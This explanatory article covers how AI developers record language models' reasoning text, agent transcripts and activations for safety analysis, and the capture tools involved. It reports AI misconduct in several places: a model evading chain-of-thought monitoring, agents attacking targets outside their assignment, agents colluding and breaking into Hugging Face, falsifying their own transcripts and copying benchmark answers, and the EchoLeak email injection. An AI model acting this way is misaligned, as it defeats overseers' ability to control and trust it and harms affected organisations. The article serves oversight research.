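# Recording language models' intermediate outputs and activations for safety analysis

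## What a language model produces before its final answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. Before giving a final answer, they usually generate a lot of other text, such as working notes, drafts they later correct, and commands to a search engine or code interpreter. This text is called *intermediate output*. The network also computes *activations*, which are vectors of numbers, at every layer as it predicts each piece of text. AI developers and some outside researchers record both to check why a model gave its answer, whether it concealed anything, and what an agent did in the hours before something went wrong.

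Much of the interest comes from *reasoning models*, which developers train to write at length before they answer. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can predict or check a model's behaviour by reading this written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that the reasoning gives overseers an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave, and that the chance may not last. A year later, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported a substantial drop in the monitorability of its new model GPT-6 Astra. What an overseer misses by reading the reasoning depends on how the network produces text.

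### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, a type of network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model developed by Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued it with "Austin".

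First, software splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks (about ten here). Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a vector in a table. The length of the vector varies with the size of the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a Llama-type model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

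From here on every token has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. If $h_{\ell}$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, then

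$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{feedforward}_{\ell}$$

The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several *heads* working in parallel, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what each head does. It computes a *query* vector $q_i$ for the current token $i$, and a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* for that token and every earlier one. The match between query and key decides how much weight token $j$ gets:

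$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values and writes the result into the current token's residual stream. This lets "is", the last token of the prompt, take in information from "Dallas" and "capital". A head can only use the current token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt.

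The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, passes the product through a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's vector and multiplies it by an *unembedding* matrix, which produces one score, or *logit*, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the vocabulary had only three entries and "Austin" scored 5, "Houston" 3 and "a" 1, their probabilities would be about 87, 12 and 2 per cent.

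Separate software then picks the next token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds of this loop. The loop stops when the model generates a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

Somewhere in the first round, the model had to get from Dallas to Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for that step in the activations. They found *features*, which are patterns of activity that they could match to a concept. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with the features for "capital" promoted "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".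 This is good evidence that the model took the hidden step, although the team also saw a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it. The method works through an approximate copy of the model, and the team estimated that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Records made of text

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Older models produced one when users asked for it. Korbak and colleagues give little weight to these chains because training had pushed them, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless. Reasoning models learn to produce a chain of thought through training that rewards the final result, which leaves the reasoning freer to contain things that the answer would not.

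A *draft* is an early version of an answer, a *critique* is text that lists the draft's faults, and a *revision* is the version that follows. All three may appear in a single chain of thought, or they may come from separate calls to one model or to two different models. If the calls are separate, a log of only the last one lacks the draft and the critique.

*Discarded samples* are outputs that a model generates but the user never sees. A model chooses tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, and a system can generate several, score them and deliver one. A safety system may also reject a suspicious action and have the model try again. Because discarded samples come from the same model and prompt as the final output, they show what the model might well have done.

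A *tool call* is text in a fixed format that requests an action from the surrounding software, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. The software performs the action and returns the result to the model as more tokens. Tool calls are the most important part of an agent's text because they are the only part that changes anything outside the conversation. The *transcript* is the ordered record of everything the model received, wrote and did in one run.

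### Records made of numbers

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in a running model where software can copy out numbers. The *output probabilities* are the easiest of these numbers to interpret. They show which other tokens were nearly as likely as the chosen one. A high probability means only that a token fits the text so far, and a model can assign a high probability to a false statement.

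*Activations* include the residual stream at every layer and the results inside the attention and feed-forward parts. In a model of Gaperon's size, saving the residual stream once after each layer takes 131,072 numbers per token, while the text record takes a single integer. Activations are also hard to interpret, because no single number in the residual stream needs to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Analysts must therefore look for directions and combinations of numbers, for instance with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations.

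The *attention pattern* is the table of weights $a_{i,j}$ that shows how much each token drew on each earlier one. Analysts often want this table but often cannot get it, because the fast attention routines in commercial use never write the full table to memory. The *key-value cache* keeps the keys and values of all tokens so far in memory, so the model does not have to recompute them in every round of the loop. The serving software frees this memory when the request ends.

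Anyone who has kept the tokens and the exact version of the model can obtain the activations later by running the text through the model again, which is called *recomputation*. This works because a pass through the network is a fixed calculation for a given model and tokens, apart from small rounding differences. A discarded sample that was not saved cannot be recovered this way, because the software drew it at random.

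### Why written reasoning matters, and why it can mislead

Once the model has written a token, that token is fed back in at the first layer, like any word of the prompt. Korbak and colleagues explain why the model sometimes needs to reuse its output this way. Within the network, information only moves upwards, so what a token's vector holds after layer 10 can reach later tokens at layer 11 and above, but never at layer 3. A 32-layer model therefore has at most 32 consecutive layers of processing between its input and the next token. If a task takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. On hard enough tasks, the chain of thought serves as working memory, and some of the reasoning must pass through it.

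The main reason to take a model's reasoning text seriously is that some of its reasoning on hard tasks passes through that text. Experience partly supports this. When models exploited a flaw in a test or fell for a malicious web page, their written reasoning often showed it before they acted. However, proponents of the argument concede that a harmful step may be easy enough for a model to take without writing anything.

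A model's account of its own working can also be false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. One group of features estimated the sum's rough size, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two. When they asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it may still misrepresent the computation. The model may have already settled on an answer and write reasons to fit. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, while the words describe something else. Or it may carry information in its choice of words that a human reader would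 not notice.

A simpler problem is that the reasoning may be missing. In OpenAI's tests, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted of tool calls with no written reasoning, according to the Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026). OpenAI has said that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text.

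The cause is disputed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes press reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which passes the vectors through some layers repeatedly before producing a token. That would let the model do more computation without writing anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the news site The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident its architectural changes did not cause the drop. Whichever account is right, an analyst can no longer assume that a difficult action leaves a written record.

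### When records arise

In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, computing activations and probabilities but generating no text of its own. Intermediate output appears later, in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This phase produces many discarded samples and shapes the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers reward reasoning for looking acceptable, the text may become a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training, which makes later comparisons possible.

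Evaluations yield the cleanest records, since the testers choose the tasks and can repeat them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Astra in simulated networks and found that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers could have established this from the tool calls alone, but from the reasoning they also learned that the model had often recognised the limits of the task and gone past them anyway, which rules out a simple misunderstanding in those runs. Reasoning can also reveal *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes it less certain that the result applies to ordinary use.

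In deployment, the text comes from real users, the volume is far larger, and anything no one has arranged to save is lost when the request ends. Data can also be lost this way when a test goes beyond its intended limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

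### Which record answers which question

The table below gives the smallest record that could answer each of six common questions. Answering some of them also requires running the model. For example, to learn whether a model's chain of thought affected its answer, researchers alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

In the second question, "know" means that the activations at the draft differ consistently between right and wrong drafts. Yu and colleagues cite detectors that spot false statements from the way activations change across layers, which suggests that such a difference can exist. It could exist even if the model doesn't use it. For deception and evaluation awareness, text can provide evidence that they are present, but finding no sign of them in the text is only weak evidence that they are absent.

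| Question | Least record that can answer it | Why less will not do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the stated reasons drive the answer? | Prompt, chain of thought and answer, plus reruns of the same model with the reasoning altered or removed | Reasons can precede an answer that does not depend on them |
| Did the model know its draft was wrong? | The draft, an independent check of its errors, and activations at the draft's tokens, stored or recomputed | A later correction may mean only that the model found the error on rereading |
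| Is it deceiving? | Transcript with chain of thought and tool results, where the model writes out its intent; activations as well, where it does not | A false statement by itself may be a mistake |
| Does it think it is being tested? | Chain of thought, where the model writes this down; activations, where it does not | Good behaviour looks the same either way |
| What happened in an incident? | Complete transcripts of every agent involved, with tool calls, results and times | The final answer can leave out what the agent did |
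| Has training changed it? | Several outputs per prompt from the checkpoints before and after, under identical settings | One checkpoint gives no baseline, and single outputs differ by chance |

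## Keeping a complete and reliable text record

A transcript is complete if someone who did not see the run can reconstruct it from the transcript. Many are incomplete because they record only the conversation the user saw. An agent's behaviour also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that assembles each prompt, runs the tools and decides when to stop. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. Even the inputs can be hard to reconstruct afterwards, because the task, the scaffold and the model's provider may each contribute instructions.

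### What the transcript should contain

The core of the record is the exact sequence of the model's input and output tokens. Plain text is not quite enough, because the same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and anyone recomputing the activations later needs the split the model processed.

The record must also identify the exact model checkpoint, since developers change models without renaming them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI later suggested that several changes may have combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan discuss the case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) and recommend that developers keep a change log for every version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffold code.

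The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A transcript without the system prompt would have included these replies but not their cause.

*Sampling settings* control the random draw of each token. The main one is the *temperature* $T$, by which the software divides every logit $z_i$ before applying the softmax:

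$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the earlier probabilities for "Austin", "Houston" and "a" from about 87, 12 and 2 per cent to 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so an odd choice of token is less significant in a run at the higher temperature. The record should also include the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, because it helps others reproduce the output.

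*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes a common format in which the model's message at each step of an agent's work has up to three parts: hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The tool's output follows as a separate message. The table records one such step for an imaginary coding agent trying to fix a failing test.

| Field | Entry |
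|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 0412, step 14 |
| Agent | Agent B, which agent A started at its own step 9 |
| Model | Model name and checkpoint identifier |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, seed 7731, limit of 4,096 new tokens |
| Input tokens | 18,342 token numbers in order, including the system prompt and tool descriptions |
| Context removed | Results of steps 1 to 6, now a 210-token summary; the originals stay on file |
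| Output tokens | 58 token numbers, which decode to the reasoning, commentary and tool call below |
| Raw reasoning | "The test expects UTC but the function returns local time. Find where the time zone is set." |
| Commentary | "Looking for the time zone setting." |
| Tool call | Search the folder `src` for `timezone`, using the agent's own account |
| Tool result | Full output (three matching lines), no errors |
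| Times | Call sent 14:02:07.113 UTC, result received 14:02:07.386 UTC |
| Recorded by | The host machine, outside the environment where the agent's commands run |

When the run ends, the scaffold should add the final answer and the reason for stopping to the record. If a grader scored the answer, the scaffold should also record the grader's input, instructions and decision.

Some of what an agent relies on is outside the conversation. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after use, for example the contents of a shopping cart. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what investigators need after an attack on an agent. They would also record whose permissions the agent was using for each tool call, and every read from and write to its long-term memory, because an attacker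 may have planted something there weeks earlier. For outside data, a version number is enough unless the data has no versions or the agent can change it. In those cases, the record needs a full copy.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had misidentified the instructions as the user's request or had correctly identified them as external and followed them anyway. The two faults need different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning. The investigator would also need the change log to judge whether Microsoft's patch fixed the cause. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period, and for longer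 if an investigation begins, within legal limits.

### What benchmark scores hide

Complete logs are also useful when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and most agent benchmarks report only how often the agent passed. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a written company policy. The usual score is called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds at a task $k$ times out of $k$, averaged over $T$ tasks. If a model succeeds in $c_i$ of its $n_i$ attempts at task $i$, the estimate is

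$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k}$$

For $k = 5$ and five attempts per task, a single failure reduces that task's contribution to zero.

The team started with tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which the more capable models did relatively worse. They gave two language models the instructions, log, submission and official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the benchmark should have marked the attempt as correct. The team then checked every task by hand and judged 25 of the 50 faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight there was an error in the database, a tool or the grading. For instance, a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

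Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The rise is not evidence that the tasks were faulty, since dropping tasks that every model fails will raise any average. The averages correspond to 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so the faulty half had added little to the models' scores. The evidence for the faults is in the logs, and careful readers can still disagree about it. A team at Amazon that checked the same benchmark flagged 24 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50.

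A good score can mislead too. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

The paper collects similar cases from other groups. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent because of a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, an overly strict margin for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17 per cent. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10 per cent when they installed missing software packages. Other agents scored too high because they found the answers to hacking puzzles in blog posts or copied a bug fix from a later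 version of the code they were supposed to repair, and a table of scores would not show this.

Sceptics reply that anyone who uses language models to read logs will have the same trouble with those models. The airline study partly supports them. *Precision* is the share of flagged tasks that are really faulty, and *recall* is the share of faulty tasks that get flagged. Assuming the hand-checked list is correct, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.92, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.73 and 0.96. The models missed few faults but raised many false alarms, so they are useful for deciding what a person should read but too unreliable to produce the final count. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the approach is still worthwhile because looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps.

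### How records go wrong

A common shortcut is to store a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. The agent never acted on that summary, and researchers cannot recompute the original activations from it. The summary may also omit the one sentence of reasoning that identifies the model's own rule violation. During long runs, the scaffold may also shorten earlier material to make room. The record then needs both the original text, to establish what happened, and the shortened version, to establish what remained in the model's context later.

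A text record can easily omit sub-agents. A coordinating agent may decide during the run which other agents to call, and if nobody logs them, its transcript contains only the request and the reply. Pustozerova and colleagues note that harm can arise from the way components interact even when each works as intended, so the record needs the messages between components as well as each component's logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the coordinating layer responsible for keeping the records coherent across agents and organisations.

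Clocks on different machines may disagree. If one runs two seconds ahead of another, a reply can have an earlier timestamp than the question. Synchronising the clocks helps, but giving every message a unique identifier is safer. An agent can only read a message after another has written it, so recording which messages each agent read establishes their order without relying on the clocks.

The most serious weakness is letting the system under study write its own log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends that only the underlying software be able to write to the log, and that the storage either accept only additions or make later changes detectable.

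A *hash chain* is one way to detect changes to a log. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in a chain the hash of entry $e_i$ also depends on the previous hash, $h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so an outsider with a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. However, the chain can't reveal that an event was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The sample is small, but the failure on omissions follows from how the chain works.

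Proving misconduct is therefore easier than proving its absence. One authentic entry can show that an agent exceeded its permissions, but to show that it never did, an auditor needs an independent record that would have captured any breach.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks, some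 of which were unintentionally impossible, and most were looking to Hugging Face's servers for clues to how the scoring worked.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other information that was not public. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, out of more than a hundred in their private report, so some appear only in paraphrase. The investigators say that, apart from redactions marked in the report,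 OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand by the findings.

At first the team had too little material. By the end of the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then ran a simple search for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This brought the total to about 1,300.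 All of them included the raw reasoning, and OpenAI attested that they were unredacted.

The team took a new sample of 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action, and believed that six more came from agents in the set. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost stretches when an agent's working environment was reset. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is about five percentage points either way, far smaller than the difference from the earlier set.

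The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the actions in between. The team looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between them. If message 100 came at 10:00 and message 200 at 10:30, they put message 150 at 10:15. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

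Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, and rate what it found from 1 to 5 for importance. More copies of the model wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The team says the work would otherwise have been infeasible in the time available, but it found the model unreliable. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, only three to six of them genuine. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team could go back to the transcript and correct the account, which would have been impossible with only a summary.

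GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5 per cent of the agents, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the internal model behind the other 95 per cent, which OpenAI had deactivated. A LessWrong commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that the team apparently could not run experiments to find out what had driven the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff, and that it expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. At OpenAI the team got only the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. These were enough to establish much of what the agents did and the reasons they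 wrote down, but not why training had made them behave this way.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the changes that they saw were small. Investigators therefore need an independent source to check transcripts against, preferably one that the agents cannot reach. The team used the message board to measure how much activity was missing, but agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. The team thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

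## Capturing and storing activations

An analyst who needs activations as well as text can save them while the model runs, which slows the model down and produces very large files. The analyst can instead save the tokens and recompute the activations later, which takes little storage but gives slightly different values.

### Choosing layers, tokens and precision

Developers write most language models in PyTorch, a Python framework in which every component of a network has a name. The Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability*, a guide for users of the institute's training library, uses `layers.15` for a whole layer and `layers.15.mlp` for its feed-forward part. The two are easy to confuse, but `layers.15` outputs the residual stream after that layer, while `layers.15.mlp` outputs only what the feed-forward part adds to the stream.

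The guide advises starting with a few thousand samples and no more than three to five layers, spread over the early, middle and late parts of the network. The analyst can use this small run to find the most useful layer for the question, then capture only that layer on the full data.

Which tokens to record also depends on the question. The last token of a prompt is a popular choice because its vector can draw on the whole prompt and the model has not yet written anything. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) records one such vector per prompt, from about halfway up a 32-layer Llama model. Someone studying an error in a draft needs the tokens around the error, and it is easy to be off by one because the model chooses each token using the vector at the token before it. If a model wrote "no", the vector at "no" is computed after that choice,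 when the model processes the word as input.

Most models compute in *bfloat16*, a format that takes two bytes per number and keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. Saving these numbers in a four-byte format doubles the file size and adds no information. This often happens by accident because NumPy, the standard Python array library, has no bfloat16, so its users have to convert the numbers first. PyTorch's own file format can store bfloat16 directly.

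### Hooks in research code

A *hook* is code attached to a point in the network that copies out the activation computed there. In PyTorch, the analyst registers a function on a named component, and the function runs whenever that component finishes. It copies the activation from the GPU, the processor that runs the model, into the computer's main memory. The GPU waits during the copy, so the Kempner Institute suggests allowing about one and a half times the normal running time. PyTorch hooks can access only a component's inputs and outputs, not the intermediate results inside it.

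TransformerLens, a library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, avoids this limit by replacing the model's code with its own transformer implementation, which has built-in access points. This is convenient for experiments, but Yu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for production, where the model has to run in software built for speed.

A third library, nnsight, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), keeps the original model and changes how the analyst writes the experiment. The analyst refers to activations as if they were ordinary variables, and nnsight turns the code into a graph of operations and runs them at the right moments in the model's computation. In the paper's example, setting three activations in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie", which takes three lines of code with nnsight and six with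 PyTorch hooks. The analyst can also send the graph to a remote machine that hosts the model.

### Capture inside an inference engine

Companies serve large models through *inference engines*, programs such as vLLM and SGLang that handle many requests at once. An engine processes each request in two phases. In *prefill* it reads all the prompt's tokens together, and in *decode* it generates new tokens one at a time. Several techniques that make engines fast also make activations harder to capture.

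An engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list to keep the GPU busy, and it may split a long prompt into chunks that it processes separately. The code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* takes the last row of this list. This works for a single prompt, but with several requests in the batch, it would return the last token's vector for only one request, without an error message. The capture software therefore has to label every vector with its request, token position and layer.

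Engines also speed up decoding with *CUDA graphs*, recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays without returning to Python. An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code, so it doesn't run during replay, and analysts usually have to switch CUDA graphs off to use one. This slows the model down, in addition to any time spent moving data.

vLLM now has a capture function of its own. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it borrows from *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a route for moving them. Its developers added a dummy draft model that does nothing except store what it receives, and another component writes the stored vectors to disk. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, each file contains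 the vectors from the chosen layers together with the token numbers. By default it covers only the prompt, and users must request the generated tokens. They must also turn off the splitting of long prompts.

This function captures only the vectors that pass between layers. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that can also save queries and keys for selected attention heads, so that an analyst can recompute those heads' attention weights. Yu and colleagues found that an earlier version was very slow. At one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. Version 1 captures activations inside the CUDA graph, and Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown, though they give no figures.

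When a model is too large for one GPU, the engine splits each layer's calculations across several, so a hook may capture only part of a vector. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) handles this during generation and saves three vectors per layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream.

### How DMI-Lib moves the data

DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, is the most thoroughly described capture system for inference engines. It lets the model continue while other processes move the data:

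1. When the computation reaches a capture point, the GPU copies the activation into a *ring buffer*, a fixed block of GPU memory that the software fills in order and then reuses from the start. The copy is part of the CUDA graph, so the engine can keep its fast replay.
2. The GPU writes a short note with the copy's location and length. Meanwhile, the host computer keeps a queue of labels giving the request, the token range and the shape of each activation. It can prepare these in advance because the engine has already scheduled the work.
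3. A background process watches for the notes, waits until several copies are ready and moves them to main memory together. The GPU carries on with the next calculation.
4. Another process matches the copies with their labels, separates the requests and passes the results to a database.

If the model runs on several GPUs, each GPU has its own ring buffer and adds its position to the labels, so an analyst can join the fragments later.

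The connection between the GPU and main memory limits how fast activations can be recorded. If the model produces activations faster than the connection can carry them, the buffer fills up, and a larger buffer only delays this. The operator must then either stall the model or drop data. By default, DMI-Lib stalls the model until the buffer has room, which keeps the record complete. It can instead stop recording some requests, either the newest ones or those that do not match a pattern the operator has set. Dropping the newest requests leaves gaps at the busiest times, so the remaining data is no longer a random sample of use. Stalling is safer for evaluations and incident investigations.

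The table shows how much longer a run took with capture than without it in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

| Test | DMI-Lib | PyTorch hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Offline batches, seven hooks per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 34.0–59.8% |
| One prefill step, small model | 1.36% | 114.4% |
| One decode step, small model | 5.05% | 116.7% |
| Prefill only, all 325 hooks | 574.9–725.9% | 807.0% |

In the offline test with seven hooks per layer, nnsight added 54.1 to 71.2 per cent overhead. DMI-Lib's advantage comes mostly from its ring buffer. Without it, the slowdown on the small model rose to 21.63 per cent for prefill and 63.67 per cent for decode.

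When the connection was overloaded, as in the last row of the table, the run took roughly seven to eight times as long even with DMI-Lib. The 325 hooks included the attention patterns, which grow with the square of the text's length. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about a billion attention weights. At two bytes each, they take up 2 GB, nearly eight times as much as the residual stream outputs of all the layers combined. In a similar overload, dropping some requests reduced the slowdown from 692.0 to 55.8 per cent.

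DMI-Lib's own developers produced these results, using models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They kept the database in memory for the comparisons. In a separate test, writing it to disk made the run about 5 per cent longer. The low overheads are therefore plausible for moderate captures on similar hardware, but an operator of a much larger model would have to measure them again.

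DMI-Lib also captures more than vLLM's built-in function does. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's own developers, reports that DMI-Lib makes about 438 captures per pass through Qwen3-4B, compared with 37 for vLLM, and records about 13 times as much data per token. The extra data is of little use to an analyst who needs only the residual stream.

### Three billion activations overnight

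*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a much larger capture. Goodfire wanted to train a *sparse autoencoder* on activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of features. Training this one required one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of the English Wikipedia. Capturing them at 100 tokens per second would have taken nearly a year.

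The team made capturing activations feasible by feeding the model finished text instead of having it generate any. The inference engine therefore only had to do prefill, which is much faster per token than decoding. They could also do without CUDA graphs, which mainly help with decoding. They split the model across eight GPUs and captured the residual stream just after the engine had combined the GPUs' partial results, so every vector was complete.

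The data then moved from a buffer on the GPU through main memory to disk, much as in DMI-Lib. The last program in the chain separated the mixed batches, put split documents back in order and labelled each vector with its source. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines could finish in six hours. The compressed files took up about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token.

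### What storage costs

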